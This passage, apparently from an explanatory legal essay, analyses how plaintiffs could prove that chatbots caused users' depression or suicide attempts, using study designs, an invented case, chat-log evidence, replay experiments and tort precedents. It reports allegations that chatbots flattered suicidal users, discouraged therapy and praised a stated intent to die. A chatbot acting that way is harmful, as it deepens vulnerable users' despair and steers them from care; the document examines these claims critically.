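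Studies of whole populations are possible without company data, but other events can mask the effect of chatbots. The United States introduced a three-digit crisis line, 988, in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that deaths by suicide among young adults have since fallen, and that they fell most in the states where use of the line grew most. The national decline doesn't prove that chatbots are safe, because the crisis line may have hidden an increase from another cause. Comparing states is a better approach, and researchers could make a similar comparison for chatbots if companies published how much people in each state used each version.

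### Adverse-event reports and access to data

Each of these designs needs information that different organizations hold.

| Design | Data needed | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case-control study | Causes of death or diagnoses; chat logs for the cases and for healthy people | Coroners, death registries and hospitals; chatbot companies |
| Case-crossover study | Date of the event; each affected person's logs from before it and from an earlier period | Hospitals; companies, or patients who export their own logs |
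| Self-controlled case series | Dates of admissions; dates on which each person used each version | Hospitals; companies |
| A/B test | Random assignments; later diagnoses and deaths | Companies; hospitals and death registries |
| Change of model | Dates of each change; which users it affected; rates of harm before and after | Companies; hospitals, crisis lines and death registries |

Only the case-crossover study could go ahead without a company's help, if patients agreed to share their logs. The other studies would be easiest to run in countries such as Denmark, where every resident has a number that links their hospital, prescription and death records. An independent body could match these records to users' accounts and give researchers the results without names, so that the company never saw the diagnoses. It would still need users' consent or a legal basis for proceeding without it,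 since chat logs can reveal more than medical notes.

Adverse-event reporting would be quicker to set up. Doctors and patients in Britain can already report suspected side effects of medicines through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, and Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting it to psychological harm from AI. They also want psychiatrists to take a "technological history" from new patients, covering which chatbot they used, how much and at what hours, whether it had influenced important beliefs, and how they felt without it. For a court, the most valuable additions would be the model version and the date of the first symptom, which doctors could record before anyone considered suing.

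Such a system could reveal a problem early, but it couldn't measure the risk. Regulators sometimes compare the mix of complaints about different products. If delusions made up 10 percent of the reports about one chatbot and 4 percent of those about its competitors, that would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't mean that the first chatbot was 2.5 times as dangerous, because a single news story about delusions could have prompted the extra reports. ChatGPT accounted for 68 percent of the reports to the Human Line Project, which may reflect little more than its market share.

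Reports would be most useful if regulators could then obtain the company's records and test the suspicion with one of the stronger study designs. A company has little reason to volunteer for such a study while it is being sued. Plaintiffs would question the methods of a company study that found no added risk, and would build their case around one that found a doubled risk.

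## How can it be shown that a chatbot caused one particular person's harm?

Even with a good study linking chatbots to suicide attempts, a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot caused one particular person's attempt. Evidence for this, called specific causation, comes from clinicians, relatives, medical records and the person's conversations with the chatbot. An invented case shows how this evidence can be combined.

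Nora is a 38-year-old bookkeeper in California. She had an episode of depression at 29, recovered with treatment and stayed well for nine years. In early January she loses her job. In February she starts talking to a chatbot for about three hours a night, and by March its replies include claims that her sister is tired of her problems and that therapy obviously doesn't work for her. On April 30 she survives a suicide attempt and enters the hospital with severe depression. She sues, blaming the chatbot's sycophancy. The company argues that a woman with her history became depressed because she lost her job.

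### Ruling causes in and out

Nora's psychiatrist will probably use differential etiology, a five-step method of listing the possible causes of a person's condition and ruling them in or out. Lawyers often call this differential diagnosis, although for doctors a diagnosis identifies the illness rather than its cause. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2011) describes it as an accepted method that can satisfy *Daubert*.

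1. Establish the injury. The psychiatrist examines Nora, reads her records, diagnoses a second episode of major depression and dates the first symptoms as closely as possible.
2. List the possible causes. Nora's list might include a relapse with no outside trigger, the job loss, the chatbot, drinking, thyroid disease and trouble at home.
3. Rule causes in. Each one needs evidence that it can produce this illness.
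4. Rule causes out. A blood test can exclude thyroid disease, and friends may confirm that she hardly drank.
5. Weigh what remains, including causes that nobody has identified, and give reasons for the conclusion.

Chatbot claims are weakest at the third step. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual*, a defense lawyer's critique of the manual for federal judges, approves of the manual's warning that differential etiology addresses only specific causation and assumes general causation has already been established. Ruling out thyroid disease doesn't help Nora if nobody has shown that a chatbot's replies can cause severe depression.

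Unidentified causes can also defeat a claim. In *Milward v. Rust-Oleum* (2016), a man blamed benzene for a rare leukemia that usually has no known cause. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the exclusion of his expert, who had no reliable way to rule out an unknown cause. Depression, too, returns in many people without an obvious trigger. California's courts are more lenient. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), the Court of Appeal restored a $6.5 million verdict for a man who blamed a diabetes drug for his bladder cancer. The trial judge had faulted his expert for not excluding other causes, but the appeals court held that the mere possibility of another cause doesn't defeat an expert's opinion. In Nora's case, the other explanations are more than mere possibilities, so her expert will have to address them directly.

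Elimination works best when one cause produced the illness. If a patient's rash came from either an antibiotic or shellfish, ruling out the shellfish implicates the antibiotic. But Nora's earlier depression, her job loss and the chatbot may all have been necessary to produce her harm, so neither side can win by proving that one of them mattered. Her expert has to compare what happened with what would probably have happened to a woman with the same history, in the same winter, without the defective replies.

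Forensic psychiatrists expect causation to be the hard part of these cases. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), Joe Simpson predicts that symptoms and diagnoses will be fairly straightforward, but that experts will dispute causation case by case. He compares the problem to the long debate over cannabis and psychosis, and expects companies to argue first that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose on its own.

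Listing the possible causes of harm can be painful for plaintiffs. In September 2026, social media companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence can prejudice a jury, but violence at home is a well-established cause of depression, so an expert's list should include it.

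### What a chat log adds

A chat log records both the exposure and the user's account of how they felt at the time, written before anyone thought of suing. Experts in chemical cases have no similar record, and often estimate a worker's exposure decades later from job titles and a few air samples.

The best-known example is Adam Raine's case. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for his parents, draws on his ChatGPT history from September 2024 until his death in April 2025. Its figures are allegations that no court has tested.

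| What the complaint alleges | What else could explain it or limit its value |
| --- | --- |
| His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April | Worsening illness may have increased his use |
| He mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times | A reply urging him to call a suicide hotline would count as a mention |
| OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent | About half of the flags had a score of 50 percent or less |
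| Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April | He was also sending far more messages |

The complaint links a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language to a rule change on February 12, 2025, when OpenAI allegedly stopped treating self-harm as prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. But his overall use grew by a similar factor, so self-harm may have made up about the same share of his conversations throughout. Weekly counts of harmful replies per hundred messages would be better evidence of whether the new rule changed how ChatGPT answered him.

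The automated scores are a poor guide to danger, whether high or low. According to the complaint, the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0 percent for self-harm risk. This supports the family's argument that the safeguards failed, but it also means neither side should treat the scores as a clinical assessment.

The log also contains evidence against the family's case. The complaint quotes Raine telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, years before ChatGPT existed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI relies on this history in its defense. The history is strong evidence that he was vulnerable, but it doesn't explain why he died that April rather than in one of the previous five years.

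In Nora's case, the log is most useful when the lawyers can match it with other records.

| Fact | Effect on the probability that the chatbot made the difference | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She kept applying for jobs and seeing friends until the harmful replies began in March | Raises it | People can hide depression for weeks |
| On March 20 the chatbot advised her against therapy, and she canceled an appointment eleven minutes later | Raises it a lot | She may have been looking for permission |
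| In January she told her sister that she felt the way she had at 29 | Lowers it | She may have been describing a bad day |
| Her landlord threatened eviction two days before the attempt | Lowers it | She had shrugged off an earlier threat |
| She repeatedly pressed the chatbot to agree that her friends disliked her | Could do either | It shows a belief she already held, and a product that reinforced it |

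Bayes' rule can combine such facts. Suppose a study of similar users puts the starting probability that the chatbot made the difference at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that Nora's normal life until March is twice as likely if the chatbot made the difference as if it didn't. The odds become 2 to 3, or 40 percent. If the canceled appointment is three times as likely, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the January conversation is only half as likely, they fall to even, or 50 percent, and Nora narrowly loses because she needs more than 50 percent.

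Nobody has data for these multipliers, and multiplying them is valid only if each one accounts for the facts already counted. The California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968) partly because a prosecutor had multiplied invented probabilities for characteristics that weren't independent. An expert would be unwise to present the calculation to a jury, but it is still useful in preparing a case because the expert has to consider how likely each fact would be if the chatbot were harmless. A frightening transcript may barely change the odds if a depressed person would have written much the same things to any chatbot.

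### What the log leaves out

A chat log records only what happened in one account. Nora might have had a devastating phone call on April 29 and never mentioned it to the chatbot. She might have used a second chatbot, or read a reply aloud to a friend who laughed at it. The log also doesn't show how seriously she took what she read, or whether a grim message was a confession, a draft of a short story or a test of the safeguards.

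Lawyers can also quote selectively from a long log. Suppose Nora exchanged 20,000 messages with the chatbot, of which 40 are appalling and 100 recommend professional help. Her lawyers can fill a complaint with the 40, and the company can fill its answer with the 100. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint in the Raine case used selective portions of his chats that need more context. A fairer method would be for both sides to agree on coding rules and have clinicians who don't know which side hired them rate a large random sample, along with every message from the days before the injury. The sample would give context but wouldn't settle causation, because a few terrible replies at the worst moment could matter more than all the good ones.

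Company data also needs checking. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* that in February 2026 a federal judge told Meta to supply new figures on how long people spend on Instagram and Facebook, after state attorneys general argued that the company had skewed the times downward. Measured time depends on definitions, such as whether an app left open on a desk counts as use.

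Late disclosure can be just as damaging. In July 2026, weeks before R.K.C.'s social media case was due for trial, Snap produced new data on user accounts and further expert analysis. Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026) reports that Judge Kuhl declined to exclude the data but barred the portions of the expert report that went beyond it, because the plaintiff had too little time to respond. This seems a sensible compromise, since a verdict is less reliable if the jury is denied accurate records or hears analysis that nobody has had time to check. The case ended before any jury could weigh the data. A chatbot plaintiff should ask early for the raw logs and the definitions behind any summary.

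Some chat logs are lost because users delete conversations and companies normally erase deleted ones after a set period. But many deleted ChatGPT logs may still exist, because a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI made the company preserve all of ChatGPT's output, including private chats, for several months in 2025. The order ended that autumn, with some exceptions, but the logs already saved remained accessible (Willison, 2025). Many of the alleged injuries date from the same months, so an injured user whose conversations seem lost may be able to ask a judge for access to the saved logs.

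The order also shows why preservation is controversial. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) describes a growing tension between making AI systems transparent and protecting people's data. Keeping everyone's conversations in case a few become evidence intrudes heavily on millions of people who will never sue. Preserving particular accounts as soon as a family or hospital reports an injury would be much less intrusive, but it would miss users whose relatives don't know the conversations exist.

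Plaintiffs lose privacy too. Under California law, someone who sues over emotional harm has to disclose private matters that are directly relevant to the claim, and a great deal is relevant after a suicide attempt. According to OpenAI, which had filed the Raine son's transcripts under seal, his family chose to keep only part of them sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on December 5 that a California judge in another group of cases had ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out the shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI had tried to keep those logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Publishing chat logs lets outsiders check both sides' quotations, but it can also expose friends and relatives who never agreed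 to be mentioned in the chats.

### Psychological autopsy

If Nora had died, no psychiatrist could have examined her, so her family's expert would probably have carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews with the people who knew them best. According to *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*, the psychologist Edwin Shneidman originally developed the method to help decide whether a suspicious death was a suicide. In most chatbot cases the parties agree that the death was a suicide but disagree about its cause, which is harder to determine.

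Research suggests that psychological autopsies are fairly reliable for diagnosis. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* describes work by Kelly and Mann, who compared psychological autopsies of 131 people with the diagnoses clinicians had made while they were alive. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for conditions such as depression and schizophrenia, and 0.65 for personality disorders. In other research, relatives' and friends' accounts of past suicide attempts matched people's own reports 81 to 100 percent of the time.

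Relatives have limited knowledge of a person's feelings. *The Mediating Role of Depressive Symptoms, Hopelessness, and Perceived Burden* reports that in rural China, informants' scores for an older person's depression had only a fair correlation with the person's own answers (0.59). For hopelessness, the correlation was 0.68. Jurors in a chatbot case will want to know how hopeless the user felt in a particular week, and relatives are even less likely to know that than how hopeless the user felt in general.

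*The epistemology of death* warns that grief and guilt can distort memory. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* notes that people bereaved by suicide may emphasize impulsive or aggressive behavior in hindsight. A sister who has read Nora's log will find it hard to remember February without thinking of the chatbot. An interviewer should therefore speak to relatives before the relatives read the log, if possible, and to people with no stake in the lawsuit.

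Chat logs reduce one weakness of the older method. In another Chinese study, *Completed Suicide With Violent and Non-violent Methods by the Elderly*, it was hard to find out from informants whether people had read, watched or looked up material about suicide. Chat logs provide some of that information directly.

All this research concerns diagnoses, events and symptoms. None of it tests whether an expert can correctly identify what caused a suicide, and probably no study could, because no independent record of the true cause exists to compare with the expert's answer. An expert can fairly cite a kappa of 0.84 to support the opinion that Nora was depressed, but not that a chatbot caused her depression.

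American courts have disagreed about how far expert testimony on suicide can go. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld a mother's conviction for abusing her 17-year-old daughter, who had died by suicide. The court accepted a psychiatrist's opinion that the mother's treatment of the girl contributed substantially to the suicide, although he had never met the girl. In *State v. Guthrie* (2001), a murder case, South Dakota's Supreme Court held that an expert could describe the usual signs of suicide risk but could not conclude that the victim hadn't killed herself. *Jackson* is the more useful precedent for families, because the psychiatrist gave an opinion about another person's influence on a suicidal teenager.

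Investigators who already have a suspect can find a motive in almost anyone's correspondence. After an explosion killed 47 sailors on the battleship *Iowa* in 1989, the FBI studied the letters and relationships of one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, and concluded that he had caused it deliberately. Congress consulted a group of psychologists, most of whom found the analysis unsound. Later tests showed that an accident could have set off the explosion, and the Navy apologized to Hartwig's family. The same risk applies to chat logs, which give investigators far more correspondence than the FBI had.

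The reconstruction was stronger in *Dolin*, the Paxil case. The widow's psychiatrist argued that Stewart Dolin had akathisia, a severe restlessness that some psychiatric drugs can cause, and pointed to his agitation shortly before he died. The company blamed stress at work. Akathisia has recognizable signs, so the jurors could look for something more specific than distress. Researchers have not yet found a comparable sign that a chatbot brought on someone's despair.

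### When use stops, resumes or increases

Doctors who suspect a drug often stop it and see whether the patient recovers, which is called dechallenge. If the symptoms return when the patient takes the drug again, this is called a positive rechallenge. Both can be powerful evidence that a drug caused a rash or an irregular heartbeat. They are much weaker evidence in Nora's case, because she stopped using the chatbot when she entered the hospital and started antidepressants and daily therapy there. Many episodes of depression also improve with time.

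A drug leaves the body after a few days or weeks, but Nora might still believe that her sister can't stand her long after she closes her account. If she stays ill, the company can't fairly cite that as proof that the chatbot was harmless. Nobody can deliberately expose a user to the chatbot again after a suicide attempt. A user who goes back voluntarily may do so because they are relapsing, and other things may have changed in the meantime, as they had for Ms. A.

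An interruption that the user didn't choose is better evidence. Suppose the service fails for two days in mid-March. Nora phones her sister, sleeps well and books a therapy appointment, and when the service returns she goes back to talking to the chatbot all night. One outage could coincide with two good days, but coincidence would be an unlikely explanation if the same thing happened in five outages. Even then, the pattern would show that the chatbot affected her sleep and social life, not that it caused the attempt.

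Drug-safety specialists use formal scales to combine this kind of evidence. The pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published the best-known one in 1981. It has ten questions, and an answer that is unknown or doesn't apply scores zero.

| Naranjo question | Possible points | Nora | Problem with conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | 0 or 1 | 0 | Doctors have published cases, but none is conclusive |
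| Did the harm come after the exposure? | −1 to 2 | 2 | Early symptoms may have come before heavy use |
| Did it improve after stopping or an antidote? | 0 or 1 | 1 | She started treatment at the same time, and there is no antidote |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | −1 to 2 | 0 | A deliberate test would be unethical |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 to 2 | −1 | Psychiatric illness nearly always has other possible causes |
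| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 to 1 | 0 | No conversation is inert |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | 0 or 1 | 0 | There is no equivalent |
| Did it vary with the dose? | 0 or 1 | 1 | Getting worse may have led her to use it more |
| Had a similar exposure done this before? | 0 or 1 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot heavily |
| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | 0 or 1 | 1 | Hospital records confirm the attempt, not its cause |

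Nora's total is 4. On the Naranjo scale, a score of 1 to 4 means that a drug reaction is "possible," 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite." If Nora had no history of depression and still had her job, the fifth answer would be worth 2 points instead of −1, and her total of 7 would count as "probable." That result fits common sense. But Naranjo's categories are labels for ranges of points, not measured probabilities, so a "probable" score doesn't mean that the probability of causation is above 50 percent.

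The questions about placebos, blood levels and antidotes don't apply to conversations. The questions about timing, stopping and dose do apply, but they can mislead because reverse causation can produce the same answers. Every point in Nora's favor comes from these questions except the one for objective evidence, which only confirms that she was hurt.

The system developed by the World Health Organization and a monitoring center in Uppsala uses categories instead of points. A reaction is "certain" only if its timing fits, no other disease or drug can explain it, and it responds plausibly when the drug is stopped. It must also be a specific, objective disorder or a recognized effect of the drug. A reaction is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but another illness could also explain it. Nora's case fits this category, as do probably most of the pending lawsuits. These scales help regulators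 sort large numbers of reports. In court, an expert could use their questions as a checklist but shouldn't offer the resulting label as proof.

### Replaying the conversation

Software allows one kind of evidence that medicine can't provide, called a counterfactual replay. Experts can rerun a conversation from the point just before a disputed reply to find out what the same model, or a safer one, would have produced instead.

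1. The company restores the model that Nora used in March, along with its hidden instructions, its stored memories of her, its safety filters and its settings.
2. Experts feed in the conversation up to the message in which she asks whether to go to therapy.
3. They generate 1,000 replies, because the model chooses its words partly at random.
4. They repeat this with an alternative, such as the same model after training to reduce sycophancy.
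5. Clinicians who don't know which version produced which reply count those that discourage treatment, using rules that both sides agreed on beforehand.

Suppose that the original discourages therapy in 310 of 1,000 replies and the alternative does so in 20. The harmful reply was then a recurring failure of the original, and the design change would very probably have prevented it. Even if the original would also have failed on all 20 occasions when the alternative did, the alternative would have avoided 290 of the 310 bad replies, or 94 percent. If both versions had produced about 300 bad replies, the alternative would have been no real improvement, and Nora's design claim would be weak.

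A replay could also test the Raine complaint's main allegation about design, that OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. Experts could run the same model under the old and new instructions and compare the replies. They would have to run the full service, because a filter outside the model may have blocked some messages or let them through.

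OpenAI has the technical skills for something similar. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Recovering the old system would be harder. Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT didn't require OpenAI to delete it, so plaintiffs should ask for a court order to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and everything else the first step requires. A newer model with the same name would be a poor substitute, because companies often update a model without changing its name.

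Replays become less informative as they get longer. Once the safer model gives a different answer, Nora's real next message no longer fits, because she was replying to the original one. Experts could keep her original messages anyway, but they would be testing a conversation that nobody would have had. They could ask another language model to play Nora, but its reactions would come from its training and instructions rather than from her. An expert who wanted the simulated Nora to recover could easily write instructions that produced that result.

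The result can also depend on where in the conversation experts start the replay. If they start in late April, the conversation already contains weeks of harmful replies, which may make even the safer model more likely to agree. Starting in February tests the whole design more fairly, but the replay diverges from the real conversation almost immediately. Running it from several dates, chosen before anyone sees the results, would at least stop either side from picking the date that best suits its case.

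Replaying the conversation with a safer system can show what that system would have told Nora, but not what she would have done. She might have kept her appointment, ignored the advice or moved to a more agreeable chatbot. Suppose jurors accept a 94 percent probability that the safer system would have avoided the harmful reply, but see only a 50 percent chance that a better reply would have prevented the attempt. The probability that the defect caused the attempt is then 0.94 × 0.5, or 47 percent, and Nora loses because she has to show that causation is more likely than not.

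The best evidence of whether Nora would have followed good advice in March may be her own past behavior. If the chatbot suggested on five earlier nights that she call a friend, and phone records show she did on four, jurors have some reason to think she would have followed good advice in March. If she ignored every such suggestion, a safer model might have made no difference. Either pattern is more informative about Nora than the British trial in which most participants reported following GPT-4o's advice. However, she may have been less able to act on good advice as her depression deepened.

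### Earlier illness and the legal tests

How Nora's depression at 29 affects the damages depends on how well she was in January. If she had fully recovered, she was a healthy person with a vulnerability, and the company would owe full damages for any harm it caused, even if the chatbot would not have harmed most people.

If she was already mildly depressed, her claim is for aggravation, and she can recover damages only for the worsening. Suppose she was unable to work for twelve months, but would have been unable to work for only four without the chatbot. The company owes damages for the other eight months, and for the suicide attempt if it wouldn't otherwise have happened. Colorado makes a defendant pay for the whole condition when jurors can't separate the old harm from the new, but California's standard instruction on aggravation doesn't include that rule. Medical records from before February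 are important evidence, and a person who never saw a doctor will have trouble proving how well they were.

A user's vulnerability doesn't rule out a chatbot as a cause of harm. A defense expert might testify that Nora's history made a relapse likely and that the chatbot therefore wasn't the cause, but she had lived with that history for nine years without relapsing. The relevant comparison is between a woman with that history who loses her job and reads the harmful replies, and the same woman who loses her job but never reads them. Nora's lawyers could make the opposite mistake by treating the nine good years as proof that the chatbot was to blame, even though she had also just lost her job.

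The choice between the but-for and substantial-factor tests makes less difference than the wording suggests.

| What would have happened without the defective replies | But-for test | California's substantial-factor test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nora would have been sad but would not have become severely depressed or attempted suicide | She wins | She wins |
| She would have become severely depressed but not attempted suicide | She wins for the attempt, not the depression | The same |
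| She would have made the same attempt at about the same time because of the job loss | She loses | She normally loses, even if the replies made her more miserable |
| The same, but the replies would also have been enough without the job loss | She loses on a strict reading, though many courts make an exception | She can win |

The tests differ clearly only in the last row, where two causes were each sufficient alone. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. This example fits Nora's case poorly because she was writing to the chatbot about losing her job, and might never have received the replies otherwise. To use the exception, her expert would have to explain how the replies could have led to the attempt if she had kept her job, which few psychiatrists could do with confidence.

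The wording of the test may still influence jurors, even though someone who puts the probability at exactly 50 percent, as in the Bayesian calculation, should reject Nora's claim under either test. A juror who hears that the chatbot's conduct need only have contributed to the harm may find it easier to agree that it did than to imagine the spring Nora would have had without the chatbot. Her lawyers will stress the word "contributed," and the company will ask the judge to include the sentence about harm that would have occurred anyway.

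Plaintiffs might also invoke an exception from asbestos cases. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court recognized that nobody can trace a cancer to particular fibers. It allowed workers to prove causation by showing that a company's product had contributed substantially to their *risk* of cancer. Nora could argue that nobody can trace a suicide attempt to particular sentences either. The comparison is weak because the science linking asbestos to cancer was already overwhelming when the court relaxed the rule, and the main uncertainty was whose fibers had done the damage. Nora's case involves only one chatbot, and it is uncertain whether its replies caused the attempt at all.

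## Does the user's own decision break the chain of causation?

Suppose Nora's expert convinces the jury that she would not have attempted suicide without the chatbot's replies. The company can still argue that it isn't responsible, because she made the attempt herself. An intervening cause is a later event that contributes to an injury. It is a superseding cause, which "breaks the chain" of causation, if it is so independent or unexpected that the law relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. A driver who injures a pedestrian is usually also liable for further injuries if the ambulance crashes, because collisions are an ordinary risk of ambulance journeys. The driver probably isn't liable for the pedestrian's death if another hospital patient with an old grudge murders the pedestrian.

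Bloomberg Law's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (2026) argues that judges already use proximate cause to connect foreseeable risks to injuries through complicated chains of events. But suicide cases follow a separate rule that is harder on plaintiffs.

### The suicide rule

American courts long treated suicide almost automatically as a superseding cause, reasoning that a sane adult who chooses to die is responsible for the death. California still applies a version of this rule to negligence claims, with exceptions.

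One exception is for suicides caused by an uncontrollable impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a family claimed that the defendants had driven a man to suicide by threatening and humiliating him in front of friends and business associates. The California Court of Appeal said that a negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have stopped, the suicide is an independent cause that breaks the chain of causation. But the court said that a defendant who intended to cause serious mental distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the victim could control the impulse.

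Chat logs may make it harder for families to prove that a user could not control the impulse to die by suicide. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a 14-year-old boy killed himself after a vice principal threatened him with punishment. A federal appeals court applying California law rejected the negligence claim, partly because his suicide note showed that he could understand what he was doing. Several complaints against OpenAI describe weeks of planning recorded in chat logs. A psychiatrist could answer that severe illness can take away a person's control for weeks. This will be easier to argue for a user who had delusions about death than for one who was depressed but lucid.

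Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to allege intent. The original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* pleads design defects and failures to warn, as both strict liability and negligence. The family's lawyers said that their amended version moved the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The amended version mainly alleges that OpenAI deliberately loosened a safeguard. That may not be enough under *Tate*, because a company can loosen a safeguard to please its customers without wanting any of them to suffer.

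Another exception applies to people with a special relationship to the person who died, such as hospital staff or jailers. The California Supreme Court refused to extend it to pastors who offer counseling in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counseling from pastors before his suicide, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counselors who aren't therapists have no such duty, even if they can foresee a suicide. It worried that a wider duty would discourage people from offering help or asking for it.

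OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's maker resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does. But *Nally* was about failing to help, and the pastors had encouraged Nally to see doctors. The case is a serious obstacle to Charbel Habib's allegation that ChatGPT should have alerted emergency services about his son, but a much smaller one to a claim that a chatbot's replies made a user more suicidal.

The best exception for chatbot plaintiffs applies when suicide is the very risk that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A jailer who ignores a prisoner on suicide watch can't escape liability by saying the prisoner chose to die. Similarly, if a company has safeguards because suicidal people use its chatbot, suicide is the obvious risk of weakening them. It is unclear how far California courts would let this reasoning override *Tate* when the defendant did not have custody of the person who died.

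A criminal statute could strengthen the argument that a suicide doesn't always break the chain of causation. Four of the eight suits in the California petition allege violations of the state's ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide, and one of the four also alleges manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A ban meant to prevent suicides would make little sense as a basis for liability if every suicide broke the chain. But California courts have read the statute narrowly, requiring intent and some direct participation in the death. If no employee knew about the conversation, OpenAI will argue that nobody acted deliberately, since the law doesn't treat a model as a person.

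### Songs, games and a phone call

Families have sued before over deaths they blamed on words or media, mostly without success. John McCollum, 19, killed himself in 1984 after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, including "Suicide Solution." The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of his parents' suit in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), mainly on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment protected the songs unless Osbourne had aimed them at producing imminent suicide and they were likely to do so. The court also thought the death was unforeseeable, because Osbourne had recorded the music years earlier and had no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners.

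The Judas Priest case was decided on causation. In 1985 two young men in Nevada made a suicide pact after hours of drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to the band. One died that day, and the other was badly injured and died three years later. Their families said that one song contained the hidden words "do it." The trial judge ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect subliminal messages, so the case went to trial in 1990, without a jury. He found that the words were audible but only an accidental combination of sounds. He also found that the families hadn't proved that a subliminal message could lead anyone to suicide, which in a toxic tort case would be a failure to prove general causation.

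In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky school sued companies behind violent video games, a film and several websites. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the companies owed the victims no duty because they couldn't have foreseen the shooting. It added that the boy's deliberate crime would have been a superseding cause anyway, and that liability for the content would raise serious free-speech problems.

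*Commonwealth v. Carter* is the exception, a case in which the victim's own decision didn't break the chain of causation. Michelle Carter, 17, sent her 18-year-old boyfriend, Conrad Roy, weeks of messages encouraging him to kill himself. In July 2014 he began an attempt, then stopped. According to a message Carter later sent a friend, she told him by phone to go back, and he did. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The court accepted that her words had overcome his will, and held that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech used to commit manslaughter.

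The conviction in *Carter* rested on the phone call and on Carter's failure to get help while she knew Roy was in danger. The trial judge didn't find that her text messages caused Roy's death, because he thought Roy had broken the chain of causation himself by stopping his suicide attempt.

### Is a chatbot more like a song, a person or a product?

Like song lyrics, a chatbot's replies are words, and the user chose to read them. But everyone who buys an album hears the same lyrics, while a chatbot responds to one user, whose messages may show that they are suicidal. Chatbots work through the "dynamic interaction" that was absent in *McCollum*. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, 23. When he wrote at about 4 a.m. that it was time to die, ChatGPT allegedly responded with praise and a farewell. If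 that is accurate, the reply addressed an imminent death far more directly than any Osbourne lyric did. OpenAI can still argue that incitement requires an intent that neither the company nor its model had.

Some claims are closer to *McCollum*. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He would be unlikely to win a suit against a publisher of Aristotle for printing those words. If his case depends on the ideas his son read, the First Amendment is a serious obstacle. It should be a smaller obstacle if he can prove his other allegation, that ChatGPT continued the conversation after his son expressed suicidal thoughts.

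The comparison with a person is better in some respects, because a chatbot, like Carter, can discuss one person's despair privately for weeks, at any hour. The Stanford-led experiments on flattery also found that replies swayed people just as much when they believed the replies came from an AI system. But *Carter* depended on what a person knew and did at a critical moment. The case supports a plaintiff's claim about a reply in the last minutes of a user's life, but it counts against the theory that months of conversation gradually caused a suicide, because the trial judge rejected that theory about Carter's texts.

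*Carter* doesn't settle the free-speech question outside Massachusetts either. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, which can include telling someone how to do it. A court that followed this ruling might protect a chatbot's encouragement of suicide but not its instructions.

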